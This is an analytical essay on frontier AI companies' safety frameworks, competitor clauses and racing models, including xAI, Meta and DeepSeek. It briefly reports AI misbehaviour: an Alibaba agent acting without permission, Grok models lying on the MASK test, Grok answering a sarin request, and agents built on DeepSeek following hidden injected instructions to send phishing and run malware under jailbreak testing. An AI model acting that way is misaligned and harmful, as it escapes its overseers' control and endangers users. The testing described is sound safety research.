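The clearest decline is in how firm the promises are. All three companies' frameworks now cover risks they didn't cover at first, but Anthropic and DeepMind are less committed to stopping than they were in 2024, and OpenAI has given itself more room for exceptions.

The companies' disclosure got worse in some ways and better in others. In 2025, OpenAI and Google published some safety documents late, and OpenAI skipped one. All three companies' transparency scores fell that year, which also suggests that disclosure got worse, though part of the fall came from harder questions. On the most severe risks, however, Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's account of its monitoring gaps gave outsiders information that neither company published in 2022.

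We can't say whether harm per user rose or fell. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google, but far more people use chatbots now than in 2022.

Practice improved most, especially in security, monitoring and decisions to hold back models. OpenAI's reported cuts to testing time are the main exception. Much of the improvement is recent. The 2026 AI Safety Index used evidence only up to 3 June, so its grades reflect the restricted release of Mythos Preview but not OpenAI's training pause, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's November pause.

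## Checking the record of the new developers

Most of the companies that reached the frontier after 2023 had promised far less when they arrived than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had, so they had fewer promises to retreat from. It makes more sense to compare them with what those three established developers were doing at the same date. By the end of 2024, all three had a safety framework and usually published a system card with a major model.

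It also seems fair to ask how long each company took, since no company had a framework before September 2023.

| Company | Reached the frontier | First safety framework | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | September 2023 | 2 months |
| OpenAI | Before 2023 | December 2023 | Over 11 months |
| Google DeepMind | Before 2023 | May 2024 | Over 16 months |
| Meta | July 2024 | February 2025 | 7 months |
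| xAI | December 2024 | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | 2 months, or 8 |
| Mistral | July 2024 | None by June 2026 | Over 22 months |
| Alibaba | September 2024 | None by June 2026 | Over 20 months |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | None by June 2026 | Over 17 months |

Meta and xAI took less time to publish a safety framework than OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, but their job was easier because they could copy from earlier frameworks. By March 2025, METR could list twelve companies with such a policy. The main complaints against Meta and xAI concern what they promised and whether they kept to it, rather than how long they took.

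### xAI's policies and first releases

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, and parts of it were quite firm. Under xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), safeguards counted as adequate only if a model's results on certain benchmarks stayed within set limits. One suggested limit was 15% on a test of practical virology, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best language models 35.4%. xAI also said it would have internal and external red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) test Grok's safeguards.

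But the limits were only examples, and the draft covered only models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a later version of the policy, dates the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024. So the draft never applied to Grok 4, the most important model that xAI released in 2025.

xAI had promised a finished version within three months. It missed the deadline of 10 May, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it released Grok 4 without a system card, and Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. The missing card went against xAI's commitment to share results, but the commitment was weak, because the draft listed benchmark results among the things that xAI "may publish".

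The missing safeguards were a bigger problem than the missing document. Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at launch, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 critique from the watchdog AI Lab Watch. It was also narrowly the most capable public model at the time. xAI later accepted that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, and relied on its safeguards to prevent misuse. By that reasoning, the version released in July lacked the safeguards that made the model safe enough to offer.

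xAI published its final framework and its first model card on 20 August. The card reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful requests, even when users tried to get round the safeguards. About a week later, Grok still complied when AI Lab Watch asked for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. It refused soon afterwards. That is one informal check, but it's hard to square with the card.

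xAI has now published four versions of its policy.

| Subject | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | Current models | Current models | Current models |
| Shutting down a system that makes a catastrophe more likely | xAI "would" do it | xAI "may" do it | xAI "may" do it | xAI "may" do it |
| External red teams attack the safeguards | Promised | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
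| Numerical limits | Examples for several benchmarks | Two | The same two | None |
| Protected, anonymous reporting by staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not promised |
| Condition for release | Results within the limits | xAI balances "various factors" | The same, plus a review before release | xAI judges the risks acceptable |

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, is weaker than the draft wherever the draft was specific about what xAI would do. In the draft, xAI would "immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat. In August it "may notify" them, if it decides that this is warranted. xAI also dropped the promise of external red teams for its safeguards, though it did cite outside tests of Grok's hacking ability.

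xAI's August policy was an improvement in other ways. It covered models that people were using, and it listed the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that xAI's filters should block, which the company had identified with outside specialists. It also replaced the example figures with two working limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on the MASK test.

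MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model answers yes there but no when asked neutrally, MASK counts the yes as a lie. AI Lab Watch objects that this has little to do with the danger of a model secretly pursuing its own goals, and that the limit is far too high. The limit is also looser than it looks, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14%.

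xAI broke even this limit within about a week. It released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. That may be true, but the framework made no exception for coding models. When OpenAI's Astra neared a threshold a year later, OpenAI paused some of the work. xAI explained why its limit didn't matter and released the model.

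The December 2025 version, written to comply with a new Californian law, kept both limits and added some oversight. Before using a model widely inside the company, xAI would review risks such as the model evading human control. The people responsible for reducing each risk would also carry out periodic audits, so they would be checking their own work. This isn't unusual, since seven of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero on internal audit.

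xAI's June 2026 framework is the hardest of the four to judge. xAI removed both numerical limits and the names of its benchmarks, so outsiders could no longer catch it in a breach like the one over Grok Code Fast 1. But it also promised a full risk assessment at least once a year, began to cover harmful manipulation, and said it would go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. That is the first time an xAI policy made development itself conditional. It is also nearly impossible to check, because xAI doesn't say how much risk is acceptable or who decides. Google DeepMind had made a similar exchange in September 2025, covering more risks with fewer numbers.

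### xAI's conduct and its place in SpaceX

xAI seems to have had few people to carry out a safety policy. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company. A team may still have existed, since xAI hadn't answered the institute's survey and states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers. But AI Lab Watch had also counted only a few safety staff in 2025, and Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, left in February 2026 (Nolan, *X-odus*, 2026). The next day Elon Musk reorganised the company into four areas, all of them products, and told staff at a meeting that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026).

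Former employees have been harsher. Futurism's *Safety Last* recounts that one told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* adds that Musk reportedly regarded safety measures as censorship. Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). People who leave a company on bad terms may exaggerate, and no court has ruled on Kim's claim. But the accounts agree with each other and with what happened next to Grok's image tool.

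In December 2025, xAI let all Grok users generate and edit images. By January, people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real people, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general alleges they "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a lagging product. New Mexico filed its own suit on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The company says that it tightened its protections promptly, takes action against accounts and notifies the police.

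Running Grok inside X, a social network, made this harm worse because users could make an image and spread it in the same place. xAI keeps its leading models closed, so it can repair a safeguard after release, as it did with the sarin request. It has also presented Grok's place on X as a safety advantage, because staff can watch public conversations and respond quickly to trouble. But as the image scandal shows, by the time a company learns of a problem from public posts, people have already been hurt.

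xAI's security claims have had similar trouble. In August 2025, it stated that it could stop a motivated criminal group, or anyone else short of a government, from stealing its most important model information. On the same day, reports appeared that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. The next week Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Neither incident involved model weights, but someone able to recruit an insider could perhaps have reached those too.

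SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of xAI's announcements, and the AI business is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company reported that Grok 4.7, released in September, set records on two tests of whether a model blocks harmful requests about biology and hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). This may be a real improvement, and it came too late to affect the 2026 AI Safety Index. But it is the company's own result, like the 0% and 1% on the Grok 4 card, and outside attackers from FAR.AI broke xAI's safeguards in 2026.

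### Meta

Meta reached the frontier in July 2024 with much more of a record than xAI. It had signed the White House commitments and disclosed more about its models than its rivals did. Among the six companies that Wan and colleagues have scored every year, Meta fell from first for transparency in 2023 to last in 2025.

The fall was real, but Meta's starting point makes it look a little better than it should. Developers of open models did well in the first edition largely because they disclosed more about their data, labour and computing power, which is weak evidence of how carefully they test for danger. By 2025 Meta was withholding even basic information. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Google did publish a report on Gemini 2.5, but late.

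Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model that posed a "high" risk, and would stop developing one that posed a "critical" risk. As written, this was stronger than xAI's draft, which had no condition for halting development. But Meta, which gave away its model weights, left a large exception. A model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might not qualify if people could already get the same help elsewhere.

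Meta has since rewritten the framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited it with strong threat modelling (working out how someone could use a model to cause harm) and new provisions on losing control of AI. They also found that Meta had backtracked on pausing, narrowed the range of risks covered, kept its thresholds undisclosed and treated chemical and biological risks inadequately. The board has no power over release decisions. Meta therefore followed the same course as the established developers, adding risks to its framework while weakening its commitment to stop.

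Meta's practices seem to have improved more than its promises. It now runs more internal and external tests than it did, though not for manipulation, and it pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. These changes helped raise its grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Its rank also rose from sixth to fourth, but that would have happened even if its grade hadn't changed, because xAI and Z.ai fell from just above Meta to well below it. Meta's grade is still much closer to Z.ai's than to Google DeepMind's. The index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company, which would discourage others from reporting problems.

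The biggest change at Meta is in how it releases models. Llama 3.1 405B came out with open weights only 33 days behind the best closed model, which gave anyone with enough hardware almost the full ability of the frontier, with safeguards they could remove. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. It can now watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, none of which it could do with a downloaded Llama, but outsiders can scrutinize the model somewhat less. Meta can't undo its earlier open releases, though those models are now far behind the frontier.

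### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, with open weights and no safety framework. It published detailed technical reports on how it trained both models, but the reports included little about whether the models could help someone cause serious harm. The month before R1's release, OpenAI had published a system card for o1, the model R1 came closest to matching.

Outside researchers soon provided some of the missing information. In January 2025, researchers at the technology company Cisco took 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection that covers cybercrime and other misuse, and used an automated method to try to get round each model's safeguards. R1 complied with all 50 requests, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-4o, which far more people used at the time, complied with 86%, and Llama 3.1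 405B with 96%. R1 had the worst result, but it complied with only seven more requests than GPT-4o.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a much wider gap in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* that September. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, by hiding hostile instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow such instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware.

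A US agency has an interest in finding Chinese models unsafe, but anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests, which makes its numbers more credible than a closed company's account of itself. The two studies used different prompts and methods, so we can't compare their numbers directly. Together, though, they suggest that American developers strengthened their safeguards considerably during 2025 while DeepSeek did not keep up.

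DeepSeek eventually published its own safety evaluation in the version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to that of an early version of GPT-4o. It rated R1 as much safer with an added risk control system, in which a second model reviews conversations. DeepSeek's own app includes this system, but people who download the weights would have to build their own.

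Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek 32 points for overall transparency in 2025 and Meta 31. DeepSeek, a newcomer with no safety framework, was about as open as Meta, which had led its group two years earlier, but DeepSeek mainly disclosed information about its computing power and model design, not about risks.

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and still had no safety framework by June. The Future of Life Institute gave it Fs for risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks. DeepSeek had no earlier promise to abandon, so this isn't a case of loosening. It started with much weaker safety practices than the leading developers and has done little to catch up.

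### Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral

Alibaba and Z.ai have no framework either, but reviewers found more to credit. Alibaba has safety staff in both its Qwen model team and its wider security team. It did better than reviewers expected on safety benchmarks and was relatively open about its models' tendency to misbehave. When one of its AI agents acted without permission, reviewers judged that Alibaba responded properly. Z.ai has some procedures for handling incidents and limiting risks when its own staff use its models. Both companies still got an F for assessing risks before release.

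Mistral is the weakest of the graded companies. Reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down severe risks, so its failure to publish the framework it promised at Seoul looks like a choice and not just a delay.

Moonshot worries me more. By late 2026 it had the best open-weight model but no grade in any of the main safety rankings, so a company can now reach the frontier faster than researchers can assess it.

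### Whether open weights make up for weaker safeguards

Companies that publish weights argue that openness is a safety practice. Outsiders can test an open model without asking permission, signing an agreement or taking the developer's money. They can also examine its internal workings as well as its answers. CAISI's study of DeepSeek is a good example of the independent review that closed developers rarely allow. Open weights also prevent a few companies from deciding alone who may use powerful AI.

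This is a good argument about testing, but not about everything else a company might hide. The weights don't reveal what data a developer used, which dangers it tested for or what it found. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models tend to be more transparent than others, but much of the difference comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which aren't at the frontier and had an average transparency score of 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, while the three established developers, all of which keep their flagship models closed, averaged about 41.

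The more serious objection is that outsiders find the flaws in an open model too late. If a tester discovers that a closed model gives good advice on making a weapon, the developer can block those answers the same day. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one, and they can retrain any open model to remove its refusals. Security against theft also becomes pointless, because anyone can download the model.

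So the case for open weights depends on how bad the worst use of a model could be. The benefits of outside testing may well exceed the harm from a model that writes spam or gives poor medical advice, but if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a single misuse could outweigh all of those benefits. A developer could find out which kind of model it has by testing it before publishing the weights. The open-weight entrants' record is weakest on such testing, since DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F for risk assessment.

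### Whether Chinese regulation fills the gap

A second defence is that Chinese companies publish less because they answer to the state instead of the public. If so, they should get their best grades where the state's rules are strictest. Those rules are strict on content and data but don't explicitly cover frontier risks, and the companies' grades are higher where the rules are stricter.

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment |
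|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba | C- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Meta | D- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

The three Chinese companies all did at least as well as Meta on current harms and better than xAI and Mistral, but all three failed on assessing dangerous abilities. We would expect this pattern if the rules work for ordinary harms but don't cover severe ones. It doesn't prove that regulation made the difference, because the current harms grade rests largely on benchmark results, and reviewers also marked Meta and xAI down for particular scandals.

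DeepSeek's overall grade is only about half of Alibaba's or Z.ai's, though all three work under the same national rules, so the gap can't be due to regulation either. The institute's reviewers described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Rules for a chatbot service in China also do little to control a copy of the weights running in another country.

### Whether a follower adds much danger

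The last defence is that a company behind the frontier adds little new danger, because people could already get the same abilities from someone else. This argument seems right for Mistral, whose recent models have been many months behind. It does not hold for xAI in July 2025, when Grok 4 led the field and had almost no safeguards.

How much danger companies a few months behind add depends on how well the leaders guard their models. If a leader's model refuses to help with an attack and a follower's equally capable model agrees, the follower has added a new danger, even if its model arrives late. If Barry's six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar ability by October or November. The real delay may be longer, because Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking.

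Even so, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview could use those months to repair their software, and a follower seven months behind leaves them more time than one three months behind.

AI Lab Watch argues that, to prevent misuse, a developer only has to make sure its model gives no more help than people can already get from open models, stolen models and models with weak safeguards. This favours the followers, because each additional careless company matters less than the first. But it also means that once one capable model is available without safeguards, everyone else's safeguards protect against much less.

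## Testing whether new rivals caused the loosening

The shares calculated from the safety indexes show which companies changed, but not why. If newcomers provoked older companies into loosening their practices, that loosening still counts as within-firm change. Even a modest effect of this kind could reverse a result. In the frontier version of the transparency index with Meta present from the start, the four older companies account for 13.5 of the 19.6 points lost. If newcomers caused more than about 27% of that 13.5-point decline, they would be responsible, directly or indirectly, for most of the total.

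Competition can also raise standards. A company might tighten its safeguards to stand out from a careless newcomer, and the formula would count that as the company's own improvement.

### What companies wrote about their rivals

A competitor clause in a safety framework makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implied competitor clauses in at least six of thirteen frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six rely on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If people can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, a second model that gives the same help may add little danger.

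Anthropic's clause was the earliest, dating from 2023. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to press the US government to regulate.

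OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The clause soon drew criticism, as Fortune reported. Under a less noticeable passage with none of these conditions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival can therefore affect an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

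Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September it replaced that sentence with more specific terms. Under version 3.0, if similarly capable models have few safeguards, Google DeepMind can conclude that "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It can also accept its security as adequate if that security matches that of comparable models. Google DeepMind doesn't promise to tell anyone when it bases a decision on such a comparison.

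Meta's "uniquely enable" test makes comparison with other companies' models part of the danger threshold, so another company's release can be enough to take a Meta model out of the critical category without Meta having to invoke a separate clause.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's policy used to start from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals had weaker ones. Under version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic starts from a lower level of safeguards for future models and raises it if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

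An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes what the company will do in three situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could dramatically speed up research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match them or delay. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay.

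The appendix contains no promise to delay if rivals are close and even one of them is careless. This gives newcomers a lot of influence, because each one makes it more likely that at least one rival is careless. If each close rival independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three rivals and 33% with five.

### How a lower standard spreads

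Suppose three established companies each block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. (The percentages are invented.)

1. A newcomer releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%.
2. The first company has a clause like OpenAI's. It decides that attackers will simply use the newcomer's model, and relaxes its own filters to 80%, which is still more protective than the newcomer's.
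3. The second company has a rule like DeepMind's. It sees two models with weaker safeguards than its own, judges that it would add little risk, and releases its next model at 70%.
4. The third company has promised, as Anthropic has, to match its competitors if all of them are careful. They no longer are, so it doesn't have to delay.

None of the three has broken a promise. The formula would record a large within-firm decline, although it began with the newcomer.

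The lower standard could also last if the newcomer published its weights, because the model would stay available for the companies to use as a comparison. DeepMind compares models that have reached the same capability threshold, but one may barely pass it while another far exceeds it, so a modest open model could make a much stronger closed one look acceptable.

Williams and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed. If companies accept a 5% increase ten times because each one seems too small to matter, the total risk rises by 63%. They also doubt that companies can judge each other's safeguards well enough to use these clauses properly. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know even less about a rival's model. An outsider can see a model refuse a request but may not see the monitoring behind it.

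Even if the comparison is accurate, the extra risk may not be small. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one in 10,000 of its 10 million users, or 1,000 people. If a company with 500 million users accepts the same error rate, another 50,000 people get dangerous advice. OpenAI's clause doesn't cover harms of this kind, but developers could easily apply the same reasoning to them. People can also combine two models to do something that neither could do alone.

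The companies defend these clauses by arguing that fixed promises put whoever keeps them at a disadvantage. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose the ability to do safety research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports a similar argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum also warned that judging risk by comparison could lead to "risk creep".

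This argument is strong for some safeguards, such as protection against model theft, which achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model. It is weaker for refusals and filters, because not every would-be attacker will find the least protected model and get it running. The argument also requires Anthropic to assume that staying at the frontier does more good than pausing would, and the company has a financial interest in believing this. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

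### What the racing models predict

The clauses show that new rivals could lead companies to loosen their practices, and theorists have studied when to expect this. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

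A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But if the team would have won anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster. With *n* equal teams, each wins 1/*n* of the time, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the expected loss equals the expected gain, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

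Adding a team therefore lowers every team's safety. Each team becomes less likely to win, so its own corner-cutting is less likely to hurt it, but the advantage from cutting corners stays the same. If μ and *e* are both 1, a fourth team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%, even though it is no more careless than the others.

The result changes if teams know more. The percentages below come from the paper's formulas with *e* = 0.5. A team can gain a lot by cutting safety when μ = 1, but skill matters much more when μ = 5.

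| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams to the race usually makes disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case, only the less skilled teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when more teams compete.

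AI companies can test each other's released models, so the last row probably describes their race best. In that row, the most skilled team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the second team. A newcomer four months behind puts no pressure on the leader if another established company is one month behind. If so, the pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has come mostly from one another. xAI would have mattered most in July 2025, when Grok 4 narrowly led the field.

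The model also shows why companies describe this as a collective problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff from the race when everyone's skill is known. With three teams and μ and *e* both at 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.08 if they race and 0.33 if they all take full precautions.

But Armstrong and colleagues assumed one race with one winner, while AI companies repeatedly release models to customers who can leave. Later papers relax that assumption. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race has many rounds, and a company that skips precautions moves faster but risks setting itself back. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers may find out that a company was careless and stop using its product.

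The chance of being found out can remove the incentive to cut corners. Suppose two companies share a market in proportion to their speed, and the careless one is 1.5 times as fast. It gets 60% of the market instead of the 50% it would get by being careful. But if it has more than a one in six chance of being found out and losing everything, its expected share is smaller than if it had been careful (ignoring the cost of the precautions and any prize for finishing first). So a newcomer should cause less loosening in a market where customers notice and care about safety.

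*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three frontier companies, using illustrative numbers. In every case it reports, removing the contest between the companies closed most of the gap between racing and coordinating. All of the competitive pressure in the model comes from companies already in the race.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied.

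The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a further analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high right after the opponent made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The response to opponents' choices fits the idea that carelessness spreads, but nobody joined a game halfway through, so the experiment can't show what happens when a newcomer arrives.

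### Whether loosening followed the newcomers

If newcomers caused the loosening, it should have come after they arrived, but the first big rush came before. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to produce a rival. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. That was 18 months before Meta and Mistral became the first companies to reach the frontier after 2023. One could call ChatGPT's release entry into a market, because OpenAI was new to selling products to the public, but OpenAI was already an established frontier developer.

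The later changes did come after newcomers had arrived.

| Loosening | Date | Most recent arrival | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic broadened its competitor clause | October 2024 | Alibaba | 1 |
| Google DeepMind made its protocols depend on rivals | February 2025 | xAI and DeepSeek | 2 |
| OpenAI added its competitor clause | April 2025 | xAI and DeepSeek | 4 |
| Google DeepMind removed numbers and named councils | September 2025 | xAI and DeepSeek | 9 |
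| Anthropic dropped its pause promise | February 2026 | xAI and DeepSeek | 14 |

The fact that established developers loosened their practices after new rivals arrived is weaker evidence of a causal link than it looks. Five companies reached the frontier between July and December 2024, so anything an established developer did in 2025 was bound to follow an arrival. The biggest loosening, Anthropic's in 2026, also came after the longest gap since a new arrival. Moonshot's arrival in July 2026 was followed within a few months by OpenAI's training pause, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in general releases.

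Timing could also hide a rival's influence, because a company may loosen its practices in anticipation of a rival. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which careless developers set the pace, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### The reaction to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best single case for the theory because its release was sudden and widely noticed. DeepSeek published the model on 20 January 2025. A week later, its app had passed ChatGPT to top Apple's US download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

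So a newcomer did affect an established developer's plans, according to the developer's chief executive. It's harder to show that safety suffered. OpenAI released o3-mini with a system card on 31 January, and Altman had announced on 17 January, before R1 came out, that outside safety testing was finished and the release was about two weeks away. Deep Research fits the theory better, because OpenAI launched it 13 days after R1 and published its system card late. But we don't know whether OpenAI had already planned that launch date before R1 came out.

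R1 also put pressure on OpenAI to publish model weights. At the end of January, Altman said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 it released two, called gpt-oss. OpenAI first tested gpt-oss by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it remained below the High threshold. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models, including Chinese ones, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI released models it could not withdraw partly because newcomers had already published similar ones, but it tested them more carefully than the newcomers had tested theirs.

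Anthropic reacted differently. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that DeepSeek's work was not a unique breakthrough and that the United States should tighten its chip export controls. In May 2025, four months after R1, Anthropic activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, though it narrowed the security standard the same month.

### Which rivals the companies named

None of the competitor clauses names a company, but companies have legal and diplomatic reasons not to name rivals in a policy. OpenAI introduced its clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape", three months after DeepSeek released R1. The clause describes a rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That sounds more like DeepSeek or xAI than Anthropic or Google, but this is a guess about what OpenAI had in mind.

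Anthropic cited competition as a reason for loosening its safety practices in 2026. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Those competitors could have been newcomers, but in early 2026 they could just as well have been OpenAI or Google.

Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals. It cited the unclear thresholds, the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards, and a political climate that had turned against regulation. The only other developers it named in its announcement were OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which it credited with adopting similar frameworks after its own. In that example rivals raised their standards, and all three companies were established developers.

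Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down voluntarily. Their pauses were limited, but pressure from competitors was evidently weaker than the two executives had suggested.

### Whether any company has used its clause

No company is known to have formally invoked a competitor clause, and OpenAI would have to announce doing so. Anthropic said the feared situation hadn't arisen, which suggests that it never used its old clause either. If careless newcomers had been forcing these companies to lower their safeguards, we would expect at least one of the companies to have invoked its clause.

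OpenAI kept to the fixed threshold in its first real test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August 2026 pause was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI paused even though Moonshot had reached the frontier only a month earlier, and it described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

This test can't detect every way rivals affect safety practices. DeepMind and Meta can take rivals into account without announcing it, and so can OpenAI when it assesses baseline risk. In the gpt-oss decision, for example, OpenAI compared its model with those already available, and it didn't need a clause because the model was below the threshold. An unused clause can also do harm if staff put less effort into a safeguard they expect the company to drop.

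### Different responses to the same rivals

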